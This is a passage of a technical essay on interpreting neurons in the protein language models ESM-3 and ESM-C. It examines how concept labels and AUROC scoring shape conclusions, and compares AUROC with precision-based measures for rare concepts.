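Almost all the neurons score far above the random baseline in both models, and scores are higher in early layers than in middle and late ones. The concept that best matches a neuron is most often a single amino acid, and next most often a BLOSUM62 group.

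Later neurons may be no less specific, even though scores decline with depth. Nearly all the concepts depend only on the amino acid, but Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues observed that some neurons respond to an amino acid only in certain contexts. For example, a neuron that activates on 30% of leucines, and responds to the rest as it does to other residues, scores only 0.65 on "leucine". It may perfectly detect one kind of leucine, but the concept set has no label for that kind.

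The counts by type also depend on how the best match is chosen. For example, a neuron might activate most strongly on isoleucine, less on valine, and less still on everything else. It would score 1.0 both on "isoleucine" and on the group of isoleucine and valine, because in each case every labelled residue ranks above every unlabelled one. With real data, slight noise would determine whether this neuron counts as a single-amino-acid neuron or a BLOSUM62 neuron.

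Even without a tie, the second-best concept can score almost as high as the best. A neuron that responds equally to D, E and N and to nothing else scores 1.0 on that group and about 0.98 on D and E alone, because asparagine (N) is only a small fraction of the residues that are neither D nor E. Publishing the top few concepts for each neuron would reveal such cases.

The researchers note that BLOSUM62 is central to classical sequence alignment, and take the many matches to its groups as a sign that the models have learned a comparable measure of amino-acid similarity. This is plausible, but the number of matches is weak evidence for it, because BLOSUM62 groups make up two-thirds of the concept set and are also credited with matches to overlapping classes. A fairer test would compare the BLOSUM62 groups with the same number of random amino-acid groups of the same sizes.

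The repeat concept is the exception to the early-layer pattern. It is the best match for a substantial fraction of neurons in middle and late layers. These neurons appear in roughly the same layers as the induction heads, which are attention heads that attend from a position in one copy to the matching position in the other and copy the amino acid found there. In ESM-3, whose layers are numbered 0 to 47, seven of the important heads are induction heads, all between layers 23 and 42. The position of the repeat neurons makes sense because a neuron can mark a residue as repeated only after attention has compared it with the rest of the chain. Surprisingly, many of these neurons lower the estimated probability of the correct amino acid.

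### Individual neurons

Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues give the location and score of nine neurons:

| Model | Layer | Neuron | Best-matching concept | AUROC | Sign on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 0 | 125 | Start token | 1.0 | negative |
| ESM-3 | 2 | 3282 | Helix breaker (G, P) | 0.997 | positive |
| ESM-3 | 19 | 3434 | D, E, N | 0.963 | positive |
| ESM-3 | 35 | 3011 | Aromatic ring (F, H, W, Y) | 0.963 | positive |
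| ESM-3 | 38 | 2850 | Residue aligned with the hidden one | 0.993 | positive |
| ESM-C | 0 | 2615 | D, E, N | 0.988 | negative |
| ESM-C | 7 | 907 | Hydrogen donor (K, R, W) | 0.995 | positive |
| ESM-C | 24 | 2127 | Start token | 0.99 | negative |
| ESM-C | 24 | 2224 | Residues in the repeat | 0.92 | positive |

These are chosen examples, so their scores are not typical. The sign rule matters for some of them, such as the ESM-C neuron for D, E and N, which has a raw AUROC of 0.012.

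The repeat neuron has the lowest score in the table, but it is stronger evidence of computation than most of the others. The repeat label depends on the rest of the chain, while a neuron in layer 2 can score 0.997 on glycine and proline using only the amino acid at its own position. Neuron 2850 in ESM-3 performs an even harder task, identifying the one residue that the model should copy, which requires information about both the position of the mask and the alignment of the two copies.

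The hydrogen-donor neuron responds to lysine, arginine and tryptophan, whose side chains donate hydrogen atoms in hydrogen bonds without accepting any. Serine and several other amino acids also donate, but IMGT puts them in a separate class because they accept as well. The score therefore supports the claim that the neuron responds to lysine, arginine and tryptophan, but not that it responds to hydrogen donors in general. On their project page, Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues are similarly careful, calling the neuron selective for IMGT's donor class.

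Many of the amino-acid neurons in both models are two-sided. For example, neuron 788 in layer 8 of ESM-3 is positive on phenylalanine (F) and negative on tyrosine (Y), and neuron 2105 in layer 0 of ESM-C is positive on threonine (T) and negative on serine (S). The amino acids in each pair have similar side chains and often replace each other in evolution.

The scoring procedure describes such neurons incompletely. Under the sign rule, neuron 788 can score high on "phenylalanine" because its activations there are positive and high, and on "tyrosine" because they are negative and low. The best-match rule keeps only one of these labels, so the results omit the more interesting fact that the neuron's activations distinguish the two amino acids. Reporting the best concept at each end of the activation range would fix this.

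### ESM-3 compared with ESM-C

ESM-3 and ESM-C give similar results overall, with two differences. First, excluding neurons counted under BLOSUM62, ESM-3 has more neurons that score at least 0.75 on IMGT classes or structural propensities. Several of these are for helix breakers, while Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues found no helix-breaker neurons above 0.75 in ESM-C. Second, they found no ESM-C neuron for the residue aligned with the hidden one.

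They suggest that the first difference may come from training, since ESM-3 learned from protein structures and functional annotations as well as sequences. This is possible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of training data from that of other differences. ESM-3 also has more than twice as many parameters (1.4 billion against 600 million) and nearly twice as many neurons. The search in ESM-C covered only the 3,510 neurons selected for the repeat task, so the rest may include helix-breaker neurons.

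The researchers defined "helix breaker" partly because they had seen ESM-3 neurons respond to glycine and proline, which also favours ESM-3 in the comparison. Concepts based on patterns in ESM-C might have favoured ESM-C instead. A better test would score all neurons in both models against concepts fixed in advance, ideally using models of the same size that differ only in their training data.

### The second counterfactual and the study's limits

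The study uses BLOSUM62 both to corrupt the proteins when selecting neurons and to define the concepts used to label those neurons, which could bias the results. The corruption swaps F and Y for each other, so a neuron that tells them apart changes sharply at every F or Y and is likely to look important. A neuron that responds equally to D and E hardly changes when E replaces D. The selection may therefore favour two-sided neurons and miss some that respond evenly to a whole group.

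To check how much the choice of corruption matters, Kesten-Pomeranz and colleagues repeated the selection but shuffled the residues of the intact copy instead of replacing them. This recovered 83.29% of the original neurons, and 73.5% of those matched to BLOSUM62 groups or other biological concepts.

The researchers conclude that the patterns they found are not specific to the BLOSUM62 corruption. That seems right for most of the neurons. But about a quarter of the neurons with biochemical labels were not recovered, a larger share than among the rest, so the exact number of such neurons depends on the method. The check also covers only neurons that the first method found, and the recovery rates don't show how many new ones the shuffled proteins added.

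The study covers only repeats with two copies and substitutions at no more than half of their positions. Repeats in natural proteins often have more copies, and some are visible only in the folded structure. The researchers also left out repeats with inserted or deleted residues, because the models predicted fewer than half of the hidden residues correctly in these (42.9% for ESM-3 and 48.1% for ESM-C).

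They acknowledge that hand-made concepts may miss other patterns, and suggest automated methods for finding them. The procedure always returns a best match, even for a neuron whose real pattern is not among the 166 concepts. A low best score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no clear pattern or that the list lacks the right concept.

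## Choosing the concept labels

The repeat study's list of concepts and the definition of each concept both limited what its scores could show. A label's name can suggest more than its definition supports. "Helix breaker" suggests a role in protein structure, but Pomerants and colleagues apply it to every glycine and proline. A neuron that scores 0.997 on this label separates those two amino acids from the other eighteen, but the score is not evidence that the neuron responds to helices or their ends.

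### Amino-acid labels and structural labels

A short formula makes it easy to compare labels. Suppose a neuron is always either on or off, and it is on at a fraction $r$ of the labelled residues and a fraction $f$ of the unlabelled ones. With ties counted as half, its score is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

Suppose that 36% of residues lie in helices, and that glycine and proline make up 5% of the residues in helices and 16% of the rest. A neuron that is on at exactly the glycines and prolines scores 1.0 on "helix breaker" but only (1 + 0.16 − 0.05) / 2, or about 0.56, on the structural label "outside a helix". A neuron that is on at exactly the residues outside helices scores 1.0 on the structural label and about 0.62 on "helix breaker".

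Pomerants and colleagues write that ESM-3 uses neurons "sensitive to protein secondary structure" to identify repeats, while ESM-C does not. Their evidence is neurons that match sets of amino acids, such as glycine and proline. This supports a claim about those amino acids, but showing that the neurons are sensitive to structure would require a structural label.

Hinjos and Urcelay use both kinds of label. They compute one whole-protein property, "helix fraction", from the amino acid sequence. But to test whether steering the model produces helices, they predict the structure of each generated protein with ESMFold and run DSSP, a program that assigns helices and strands from atomic coordinates. They could not do the same for coiled coils, in which helices wind around each other, so they used pepcoil, which looks for typical sequence patterns. Steering seemed to produce more coiled coils,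 but they concluded that the extra hits were just helices.

Solved structures are the safer source of structural labels, but they exist for only some proteins and often lack flexible regions. Predicted structures are available for any protein, but they contain errors, and ESMFold predicts structures from the internal representations of ESM-2. If ESM-2 represents a loop as a helix, a helix neuron in ESM-2 and the ESMFold label may both be wrong at the same residues, and this shared error will raise the neuron's AUROC. A score on a structural label can also come partly from amino acid identity, as the 0.56 above shows.

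### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In Swiss-Prot, phenylalanine (F) makes up about 3.9% of residues, tyrosine (Y) 2.9%, histidine (H) 2.3% and tryptophan (W) 1.1%. Consider a neuron that is on at every F, W and Y and off everywhere else. Its score depends on the width of the label:

| Label | Share of residues | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.1% | 0.97 |
| F | 3.9% | 0.98 |
| F and Y | 6.8% | 0.99 |
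| F, W and Y | 7.9% | 1.00 |
| F, H, W and Y | 10.2% | 0.89 |
| Beta sheet formers (C, F, I, T, V, W and Y) | 27% | 0.64 |

A label that is too narrow lowers a neuron's AUROC much less than one that is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates equally on phenylalanine (F), tryptophan (W) and tyrosine (Y), and on no other residue. With the label "tryptophan", F and Y count as false positives, but they make up only 7% of the large unlabelled group. Because ties count as half, they lower the score by only about 0.035. If the label covers histidine as well as F, W and Y, the neuron misses 22% of the small labelled group, which lowers the score by 0.11. A researcher who tried only single amino acids could therefore report a phenylalanine neuron with an AUROC of 0.98, although half of the residues that activate it are W or Y.

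Broad labels lower the scores of neurons that detect only part of a class, which also explains why Pomerants and colleagues narrowed IMGT's 15-member uncharged class. A neuron that is on at only the five polar members would score about 0.65 on the full class and 1.0 on the narrower label.

For labels that depend only on the amino acid, one can avoid guessing the right width by comparing amino acids in pairs. Let $A_{ab}$ be the chance that a random residue of amino acid $a$ has a higher activation than a random residue of amino acid $b$, with ties counted as half, and let $p_a$ be the frequency of $a$. The score on any group $G$ is then a weighted average:

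$$\mathrm{AUROC}(G) = \frac{\sum_{a \in G}\sum_{b \notin G} p_a\, p_b\, A_{ab}}{\sum_{a \in G}\sum_{b \notin G} p_a\, p_b}$$

Twenty amino acids form 190 pairs. The 190 pairwise AUROCs and the 20 amino acid frequencies determine the neuron's AUROC on each of the million or so possible groups. The pairwise AUROCs also reveal two-sided neurons, such as the one that is positive on phenylalanine and negative on tyrosine, for which $A_{FY}$ is close to 1.

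The same averaging helps interpret published scores. Pomerants and colleagues' aromatic-ring neuron scores 0.963 on F, H, W and Y. With typical amino acid frequencies, it could reach only about 0.89 if it did not separate histidine from the unlabelled residues. For the score to reach 0.963, histidine must outrank those residues at least 83% of the time. Including histidine in the label is therefore justified, although the neuron may respond to it less strongly than to the other three.

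Domain labels can be far too broad for the units that respond to them. Simon and Zou found a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes. It was active in all 45 of these domains in their test set and never outside them. But the domains are hundreds of residues long, so it detected only 1.1% of the labelled residues. If the feature is zero at all other residues, its AUROC is (1 + 0.011) / 2, or 0.506, almost the same as for an unrelated feature.

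Simon and Zou avoided this problem by counting a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere in it, while still counting false alarms residue by residue. This raises the fraction found from 0.011 to 1.0. The rule favors features that activate often. For example, a glycine detector would count as finding almost any long domain, so only its false alarms can rule it out. If the important positions are known, labeling those positions is better than labeling the whole domain.

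The same study has an example of a label that is too narrow. Three features matched the label for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in bacterial outer membranes. One feature was specific to these receptors (F1 0.998), while the other two also responded to other beta barrels (F1 0.793 and 0.611). AUROC would hardly have distinguished the three. If the feature with an F1 of 0.611 misses no labeled residues, about 56% of its activations fall outside the label. If the label covers 0.1% of residues, these false positives lower the AUROC by less than 0.001.

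### Tests with missing and extra labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) test how well 18 measures detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They start with the correct label for a neuron, or the best available one. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive mark with probability one half to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add positive marks at random to double their number. A measure succeeds on a neuron if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001. It passes a test if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons.

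The researchers ran both tests in eight settings. Six used image models, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. They also simulated ideal neurons that activate exactly where the concept is present, for concepts covering 0.01% to about 50% of inputs.

Their names for the measures can mislead anyone who looks up AUROC in the results. What they call "AUC" treats the neuron's thresholded activation as the truth and uses the concept label to predict it. The score in protein studies goes the other way, with the activation ranking residues and the label as the truth. This is their "Inverse AUC", and they list Bykov and colleagues' measure under the same name. The two directions fail opposite tests:

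| Measure | Their name | Missing labels, real / simulated | Extra labels, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, label as truth | Inverse AUC | 52.81% / 60% | 99.99% / 100% |
| AUROC, neuron as truth | AUC | 94.96% / 100% | 59.18% / 60% |
| AUPRC, label as truth | Inverse AUPRC | 99.15% / 100% | 95.58% / 89.54% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.68% / 100% | 99.82% / 100% |
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99.41% / 100% | 99.92% / 100% |

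AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the fraction of detected residues that carry the label) against recall (the fraction of labelled residues detected). The version that protein researchers would compute falls short of the 90% mark only in the simulated extra-labels test. It does so because of concepts that cover about half of the inputs, and few protein labels are that common.

The simulated AUROC results follow from the formula for on-off neurons. If an ideal neuron's concept covers a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, deleting half of the labels lowers its score by $\gamma / (2(2 - \gamma))$. The drop is 0.026 for a concept that covers 10% of inputs, but only 0.00025 for one that covers 0.1%. It is large enough to count as a success only if the concept covers more than about 0.4% of inputs. Doubling the number of labels lowers the score by 0.25, however common the concept is.

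In these simulations, AUROC still ranks the correct label first, by a margin that shrinks as the concept becomes rarer. With real neurons, noise or an uneven response can easily outweigh a small margin. The pass rate also depends on how large a drop the test requires. For the output neurons of one image classifier, AUROC passed the missing-labels test on 78% of neurons when the required drop was 0.0001, 21% when it was 0.001 and 4% when it was 0.01.

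The results for each setting show the same dependence on frequency. In the missing-labels test, AUROC succeeded on every neuron for a set of bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of images. For the GPT-2 neurons, its success rates were 34% and 29%. Most amino-acid labels are closer in frequency to the bird attributes, since even tryptophan is well above 0.4%. A high AUROC on a rare Swiss-Prot label, such as active sites, is weak evidence that the label is broad enough.

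Random deletions are a crude model of a narrow concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. AUROC succeeded on 54% of neurons with real subcategories and 52% with random ones. For supercategories, the rates were 96% with real ones and 100% with random ones.

The researchers also compared the measures on neurons whose correct concept was known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. A measure gets 1 if it scores every correct pairing of neuron and concept higher than every incorrect one. AUROC with the label as truth averaged 0.757, while the best measure, Pearson correlation, averaged 0.877. The researchers acknowledge that output neurons may behave differently from neurons inside a model, but the comparison is still a good reason to report another measure alongside AUROC when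 choosing between labels.

One option is to take the harmonic mean of the two directions of AUROC, which is closer to the lower of the two scores. The neuron for F, W and Y scores 0.97 on "tryptophan" in the usual direction but only 0.57 in the other, because most of the residues that activate it are not tryptophan. For F, H, W and Y, the two scores are 0.89 and 0.99. The harmonic mean is 0.72 for tryptophan, 0.94 for F, H, W and Y, and 1.0 for the correct label. In Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations, this combination passed both tests at every frequency. On one set of real neurons, it scored 89% on the test for missing labels, just below the 90% needed to pass. It also requires a threshold for when a neuron counts as on, which ordinary AUROC does not.

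### Why the highest score tends to go to a narrow concept

Assigning each neuron to its best-matching concept turns this weak penalty into a preference for narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues observed this preference in image models with INVERT, their method for labelling neurons by AUROC. It searches for the highest-scoring label and can combine labels using AND, OR and NOT. They applied it to 50 random neurons from each of four image classifiers, using 1,000 image classes and 473 broader categories. The highest-scoring label was usually an individual class, which covers 0.1% of the images.

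INVERT lets the user set the minimum share of inputs a label must cover. For one neuron, the best label covering 0.3% of images was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUROC of 0.96. Raising the minimum to 0.5% gave a label for recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, and the AUROC fell to 0.92. A minimum of 1% gave a broader label for public transport and motor vehicles, with some exceptions, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. The neuron may respond most strongly to a few kinds of large vehicle and more weakly to many others, and the three labels together describe it better than any one of them, including the narrowest, which scored highest.

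A single minimum frequency would work badly for proteins because a 1% cutoff would keep tryptophan but exclude many binding-site and active-site labels. It makes more sense to set separate minimums for amino-acid labels and site labels, and to publish the best label at several widths.

Combining labels with AND is useful for neurons that respond to an amino acid only in certain contexts. A neuron that is active only at leucines in helices gets mediocre scores on "leucine" and "helix" separately, but 1.0 on "leucine AND helix". The combined label is narrower than either part, so the preference for narrow labels applies to it too.

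The concept with the highest AUROC is not always the right one, even with complete labels. Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT, which selects concepts by AUROC, on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, where the correct class is known. It selected that class for 73.2%, 82.2% and 86.9% of neurons, compared with about 19% for an older method based on the overlap between activations and labelled image regions.

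### Overlapping groups

Two labels with the same members always get the same score, so researchers need a rule that doesn't depend on the data to choose which name to give the neuron. Pomerants and colleagues count such neurons under BLOSUM62. Their rule applies to eight of their 25 IMGT classes and to one of their four structural-propensity labels, the turn formers (D, N and S).

The rule affects the comparison of ESM-3 and ESM-C. The count of IMGT matches includes a neuron for R, K and H but omits one for D and E, even though that neuron matches the acidic class perfectly. It also omits turn-former neurons. The comparison may still be fair, since the same rule applies to both models, but the counts don't include every biochemical or structure-related neuron.

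Concept labels that cover the same residues always get the same score, so they can be merged before scoring and listed under every name that applies. The entry for D and E would then read "acidic, negatively charged, hydrogen acceptor, BLOSUM62 group", which makes clear that the score cannot distinguish between these descriptions. For sets that overlap without being identical, it helps to score the neuron on the residues where the labels disagree. For example, a neuron for F, W and Y differs from one for F, H, W and Y only in its response to histidine.

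### When unlabelled residues have the concept

Because curated annotations are incomplete, some unlabelled residues have the concept, and a good neuron loses points for activating on them.

How much it loses depends on how common the concept is. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of residues that truly have the concept and $c$ the fraction of these that carry the label. If the missing labels are a random sample, the fraction of unlabelled residues that have the concept is

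$$u = \frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-c\pi}$$

When the neuron compares a labelled residue with one of these, it does no better than chance, because both have the concept. A neuron with a true AUROC of $A$ therefore gets an observed score of $A - u(A - 0.5)$. For a perfect neuron, the observed scores are:

| True share of residues | Half of them labelled | One in ten labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
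| 1% | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| 36% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Randomly missing labels barely change AUROC for rare sites, so they cannot explain why a neuron scores only 0.85 on a binding site that covers 1% of residues. AUROC fails the missing-labels test because of this insensitivity, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it is an advantage when the labels are known to be incomplete. Missing labels lower precision much more, since a perfect detector has a precision of only 0.5 if half of the true sites are unlabelled.

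The last row of the table is for helices. Swiss-Prot takes its helix annotations from solved structures, which most entries lack, so the helices in those entries are unlabelled. If a tenth of the proteins have solved structures, a perfect helix neuron scores 0.83 over the whole dataset. Restricting the data to those proteins raises the score to nearly 1.0.

Hinjos and Urcelay take a similar precaution for all their site labels by drawing the unlabelled residues from the same proteins as the labelled ones. They do this mainly so that a unit cannot score well just by recognising the protein, but it also excludes proteins that curators have not annotated for the concept at all. It does not help when curators have marked only one of two binding sites in a protein, and can even make that problem worse, because the unmarked site then makes up a larger share of the comparison group.

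Simon and Zou found several apparent false alarms that were probably due to missing labels. One feature activates on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins with a high activation had the Swiss-Prot annotation for this motif. In the remaining protein, the region around the activated residue closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro, a database of protein families and domains, lists a Nudix motif. Another feature led them to proteins that lacked the peptidase S1 domain label but had it in other databases.

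Their third case concerns glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activated the feature had only a text description of this activity, with no binding sites marked. The researchers used the sites marked in one protein to suggest where the sites might be in the others, and note that these suggestions need further validation.

These cases show that Swiss-Prot labels are sometimes missing, but not how often. The researchers looked only where a feature was already active, so they would have missed any true site that activates no feature. To estimate the rate for one concept, a curator could check a random sample of unlabelled residues. For a rare concept, sampling residues at different activation levels and weighting the results by how common each level is would be more efficient.

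If there is a specific reason to doubt a residue's "no" label, it is better to leave the residue out of both the positive and negative groups, as Pomerants and colleagues do with additional repeats in the same protein. A glycosyltransferase with no marked binding sites is a good candidate for exclusion. The rule has to be the same for every neuron, because removing only the false alarms that look plausible for a favoured neuron would raise its score unfairly.

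### Labels copied between similar proteins

Missing labels are rarely a random sample. Experiments have identified the active or binding sites of relatively few proteins, and curators often extend these annotations to similar sequences. Such a label means that a residue lines up with a known site in a related protein. The site usually has the same function, but a neuron can also match the label by responding to the protein family.

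Suppose 1,000 residues in a dataset bind a certain metal. Of these, 800 are in one well-studied family and 200 are in unrelated proteins. Curators have labelled all 800 by similarity, but experiments have identified only 20 of the other 200. A neuron that is active only at the family's sites detects 800 of the 820 labelled residues and has an AUROC of 0.988. With complete labels, it would score 0.90. A neuron that detects every metal-binding site scores almost 1.0 in both cases, so the missing labels reduce the difference between the two neurons from 0.10 to about 0.01.

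Copying can also create false labels. Suppose 100 of the 800 family members have lost the ability to bind the metal but still carry the label. The family detector's score stays at 0.988. The neuron that tracks actual binding is off at 100 of the 820 labelled residues, so its score falls to 0.94, and it ranks below the family detector even though it is better at detecting metal binding.

UniProt's evidence codes separate experimental annotations from those based on sequence similarity or automatic rules. Researchers can use them to score neurons on experimental labels alone and leave the other labels out of both the positive and negative groups. If experiments support 50 of the 820 labels in the original example, 30 in the family and 20 outside it, the family detector's score drops to 0.80, while the general neuron's stays at almost 1.0. But 50 labels give a much less precise score than 820,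 and experiments tend to concentrate on well-studied families.

Agreement between databases does not solve the problem, because many of them identify families from sequence. InterPro, which Simon and Zou used to check the Nudix motif, combines such sequence signatures. Its entry is good evidence that the sequence contains the motif and that the Swiss-Prot label was missing, but weaker evidence that the protein has the associated enzyme activity. Testing whether a neuron detects a motif requires only labels for the sequence pattern, whereas testing whether it detects a function requires experimentally confirmed sites, preferably in several unrelated families.

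## Rare concepts and the false positives AUROC hides

A concept restricted to experimentally confirmed sites may cover fewer than one residue in a thousand. On a concept that rare, a neuron can have an AUROC of 0.95 even though 98% of the residues that activate it lack the label.

### Prevalence and precision

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, the fraction of residues that carry the label. The true-positive rate depends only on the labelled residues, and the false-positive rate only on the unlabelled ones. Adding more unlabelled residues of the same kind raises the number of false positives and the total number of unlabelled residues in the same proportion, so the ROC curve and the area under it stay the same.

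Precision, the fraction of detected residues that carry the label, mixes the two groups. If the prevalence is $\pi$, the true-positive rate (or recall) is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Consider a neuron that is on at 95% of labelled residues and 5% of unlabelled ones. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95 at any prevalence. In a dataset of a million residues, its detections break down as follows:

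| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Even in the last row, the neuron is informative, since the label is about 19 times as common among the residues that activate it as in the whole dataset. But naming the neuron after the concept would be misleading.

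For the neuron to reach 50% precision at 0.1% prevalence with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. Its AUROC would rise only from 0.95 to 0.975. For rare concepts, the AUROCs of a poor detector and a fairly good one can both be near 1 and differ by only a few hundredths.

### From a score to a number of residues

One minus the AUROC is the chance that a random unlabelled residue outranks a random labelled one, with ties counted as half. Multiplying this chance by the number of unlabelled residues gives the average number that outrank a labelled residue. In a 300-residue protein with one labelled residue, about 15 of the other 299 outrank it on average at an AUROC of 0.95, about 3 at 0.99, and about 0.3 at 0.999. This assumes that the neuron separates labelled from unlabelled residues as well within a protein as it does across the whole dataset.

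This arithmetic helps explain why Pomerants and colleagues set a stricter cut-off for the residue aligned with the hidden one. In a 300-residue protein, a neuron at their usual cut-off of 0.75 would rank about 75 residues above the right one. Even their example neuron, which scores 0.993, would rank an average of two above it.

An average of two can arise in different ways. The aligned residue might have the highest activation in 99.3% of proteins and the lowest in the rest, or it might have the third highest in every protein. Both patterns give an AUROC of 0.993, but the most active residue is almost always the right one in the first case and never in the second. For concepts with one residue per protein, reporting how often that residue has the highest activation is therefore useful.

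### The search for object detectors in image models

Researchers who study image models ran into the same problem earlier. Several groups had looked for hidden units that detect a particular kind of object, but they had used different measures of selectivity and reached different conclusions. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the measures on 5,210 units of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

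Two of the measures came from earlier studies of single units. One was precision among the 60 images with the highest activations, and earlier work had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75. The other was class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which compares the mean activation on one class, $\mu_A$, with the mean on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

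Gale and colleagues also computed recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images with higher activations than every image outside the class. A fourth measure, maximum informedness, is the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold.

One unit had a recall of only 0.08 for monarch butterflies at perfect precision, even though it looked like a nearly perfect detector by its top-60 precision (0.97) and CCMAS (0.9). At least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did. No other unit analysed had higher recall at perfect precision.

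Gale and colleagues describe a second monarch unit in more detail. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, but the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that selected only those 60 images would find fewer than 5% of them. Another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of maximum informedness, 0.82, found most of the monarchs but also selected far more images of other things. The paper reports that over 99% of the images selected at that threshold were false positives. Its counts imply slightly less, but nearly all were still false positives because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the dataset.

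CCMAS was high for many units because a unit that is zero on most images has a very low mean outside its preferred class. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed scored above 0.9. The measure is also unsuitable for the gated neurons of ESM-3 and ESM-C, whose negative activations can bring the denominator close to zero.

Gale and colleagues conclude that signal-detection measures describe selectivity better, and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. Their case is convincing for the combination of measures, but less so for informedness alone. The best unit had a maximum informedness of 0.91. An on-off unit with that value has an AUROC of (1 + 0.91) / 2, or about 0.96, and neither measure depends on prevalence. The unit was still a poor detector, as its share of false positives showed.

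They also suggest a more lenient standard, under which a unit counts as a detector if some threshold gives more hits than either misses or false alarms, so that recall and precision both exceed 50%. The neuron in the table above meets this standard only for concepts that cover more than 5% of residues.

### What the other measures add

**Average precision**, the usual way to compute AUPRC, is the mean of the precisions at the activation of each labelled residue. In the ten-residue GFP example, the precision is 1 at E5, L7 and E6, 4/6 at K3 and 5/8 at M1, which gives an average of 0.86. With 100 copies of every unlabelled residue, the AUROC would still be 0.82, but average precision would fall to 0.61. It would stay that high because the three highest activations still belong to labelled residues.

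A neuron unrelated to the concept has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so a value of 0.30 is worse than chance at 50% prevalence and 300 times chance at 0.1%. For this reason, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, advises reporting the prevalence alongside the score. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to find neurons in language models that respond to personality traits. Each of their five traits covers 12 of the 60 questionnaire items, so the chance level is the same for all five, whereas protein concepts differ in prevalence by factors of a thousand or more.

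Software can also badly miscalculate the area under a precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that, unlike points on an ROC curve, points on a precision-recall curve cannot be joined by straight lines. For example, a sparse autoencoder feature that is zero everywhere has an average precision of 0.001 on a concept with a prevalence of 0.1%. Many programs start the curve at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, and a straight line from there to the feature's only real point gives an area of 0.50. This error can inflate the score of any unit with many tied activations.

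**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Simon and Zou use it for sparse autoencoder features. It requires a threshold, and choosing the one with the best F1 inflates the score unless the final F1 is computed on other proteins. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, sets the threshold so that the number of detections equals the number of positives, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. This rule is easy to apply to a neuron, but its threshold can be far from the one that gives the highest F1. F1 also depends on prevalence. For the neuron in the table, it falls from 0.95 at 50% prevalence to 0.04 at 0.1%.

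**Recall at a fixed precision** is the share of a concept's sites that a neuron can find while keeping false positives within a chosen limit. Gale and colleagues' strictest measure allows no false positives, so a single residue can determine the result. They also used a limit of 5% of flagged residues, which is less sensitive to single residues but still unreliable when labels are incomplete. If half of a concept's true sites are unlabelled, even a perfect detector could have a recall close to zero at 95% precision.

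**Partial AUROC** is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false-positive rate. It does not depend on prevalence, and a standard correction rescales it so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The maximum is hard to choose. A common choice is 0.1, but at 0.1% prevalence, even a neuron with perfect recall has only 1% precision at that point. A maximum close to the prevalence is more informative because precision there can reach about 50%. However, such a small maximum requires a large dataset. With 10,000 unlabelled residues and a maximum of 0.001, only the ten highest-scoring unlabelled residues affect the score.

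### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall curves are more informative when positives are rare. They simulated two classifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.8. The first scored some positives clearly higher than nearly all negatives but mixed others in with the negatives. The second gave most positives fairly high scores, but many negatives scored just as high. Their score distributions imply that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first finds 32% of positives and the second 4%. The first also had the higher AUPRC.

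They also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small regulatory molecules, on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Another had an AUROC of only 0.772 but an AUPRC of 0.106. Someone who could check only the top candidates would probably prefer the second program.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that imbalance does not inflate AUROC. They see it as a strength that AUROC stays the same as imbalance grows and precision falls. They also point out that partial AUROC separates Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers without depending on prevalence.

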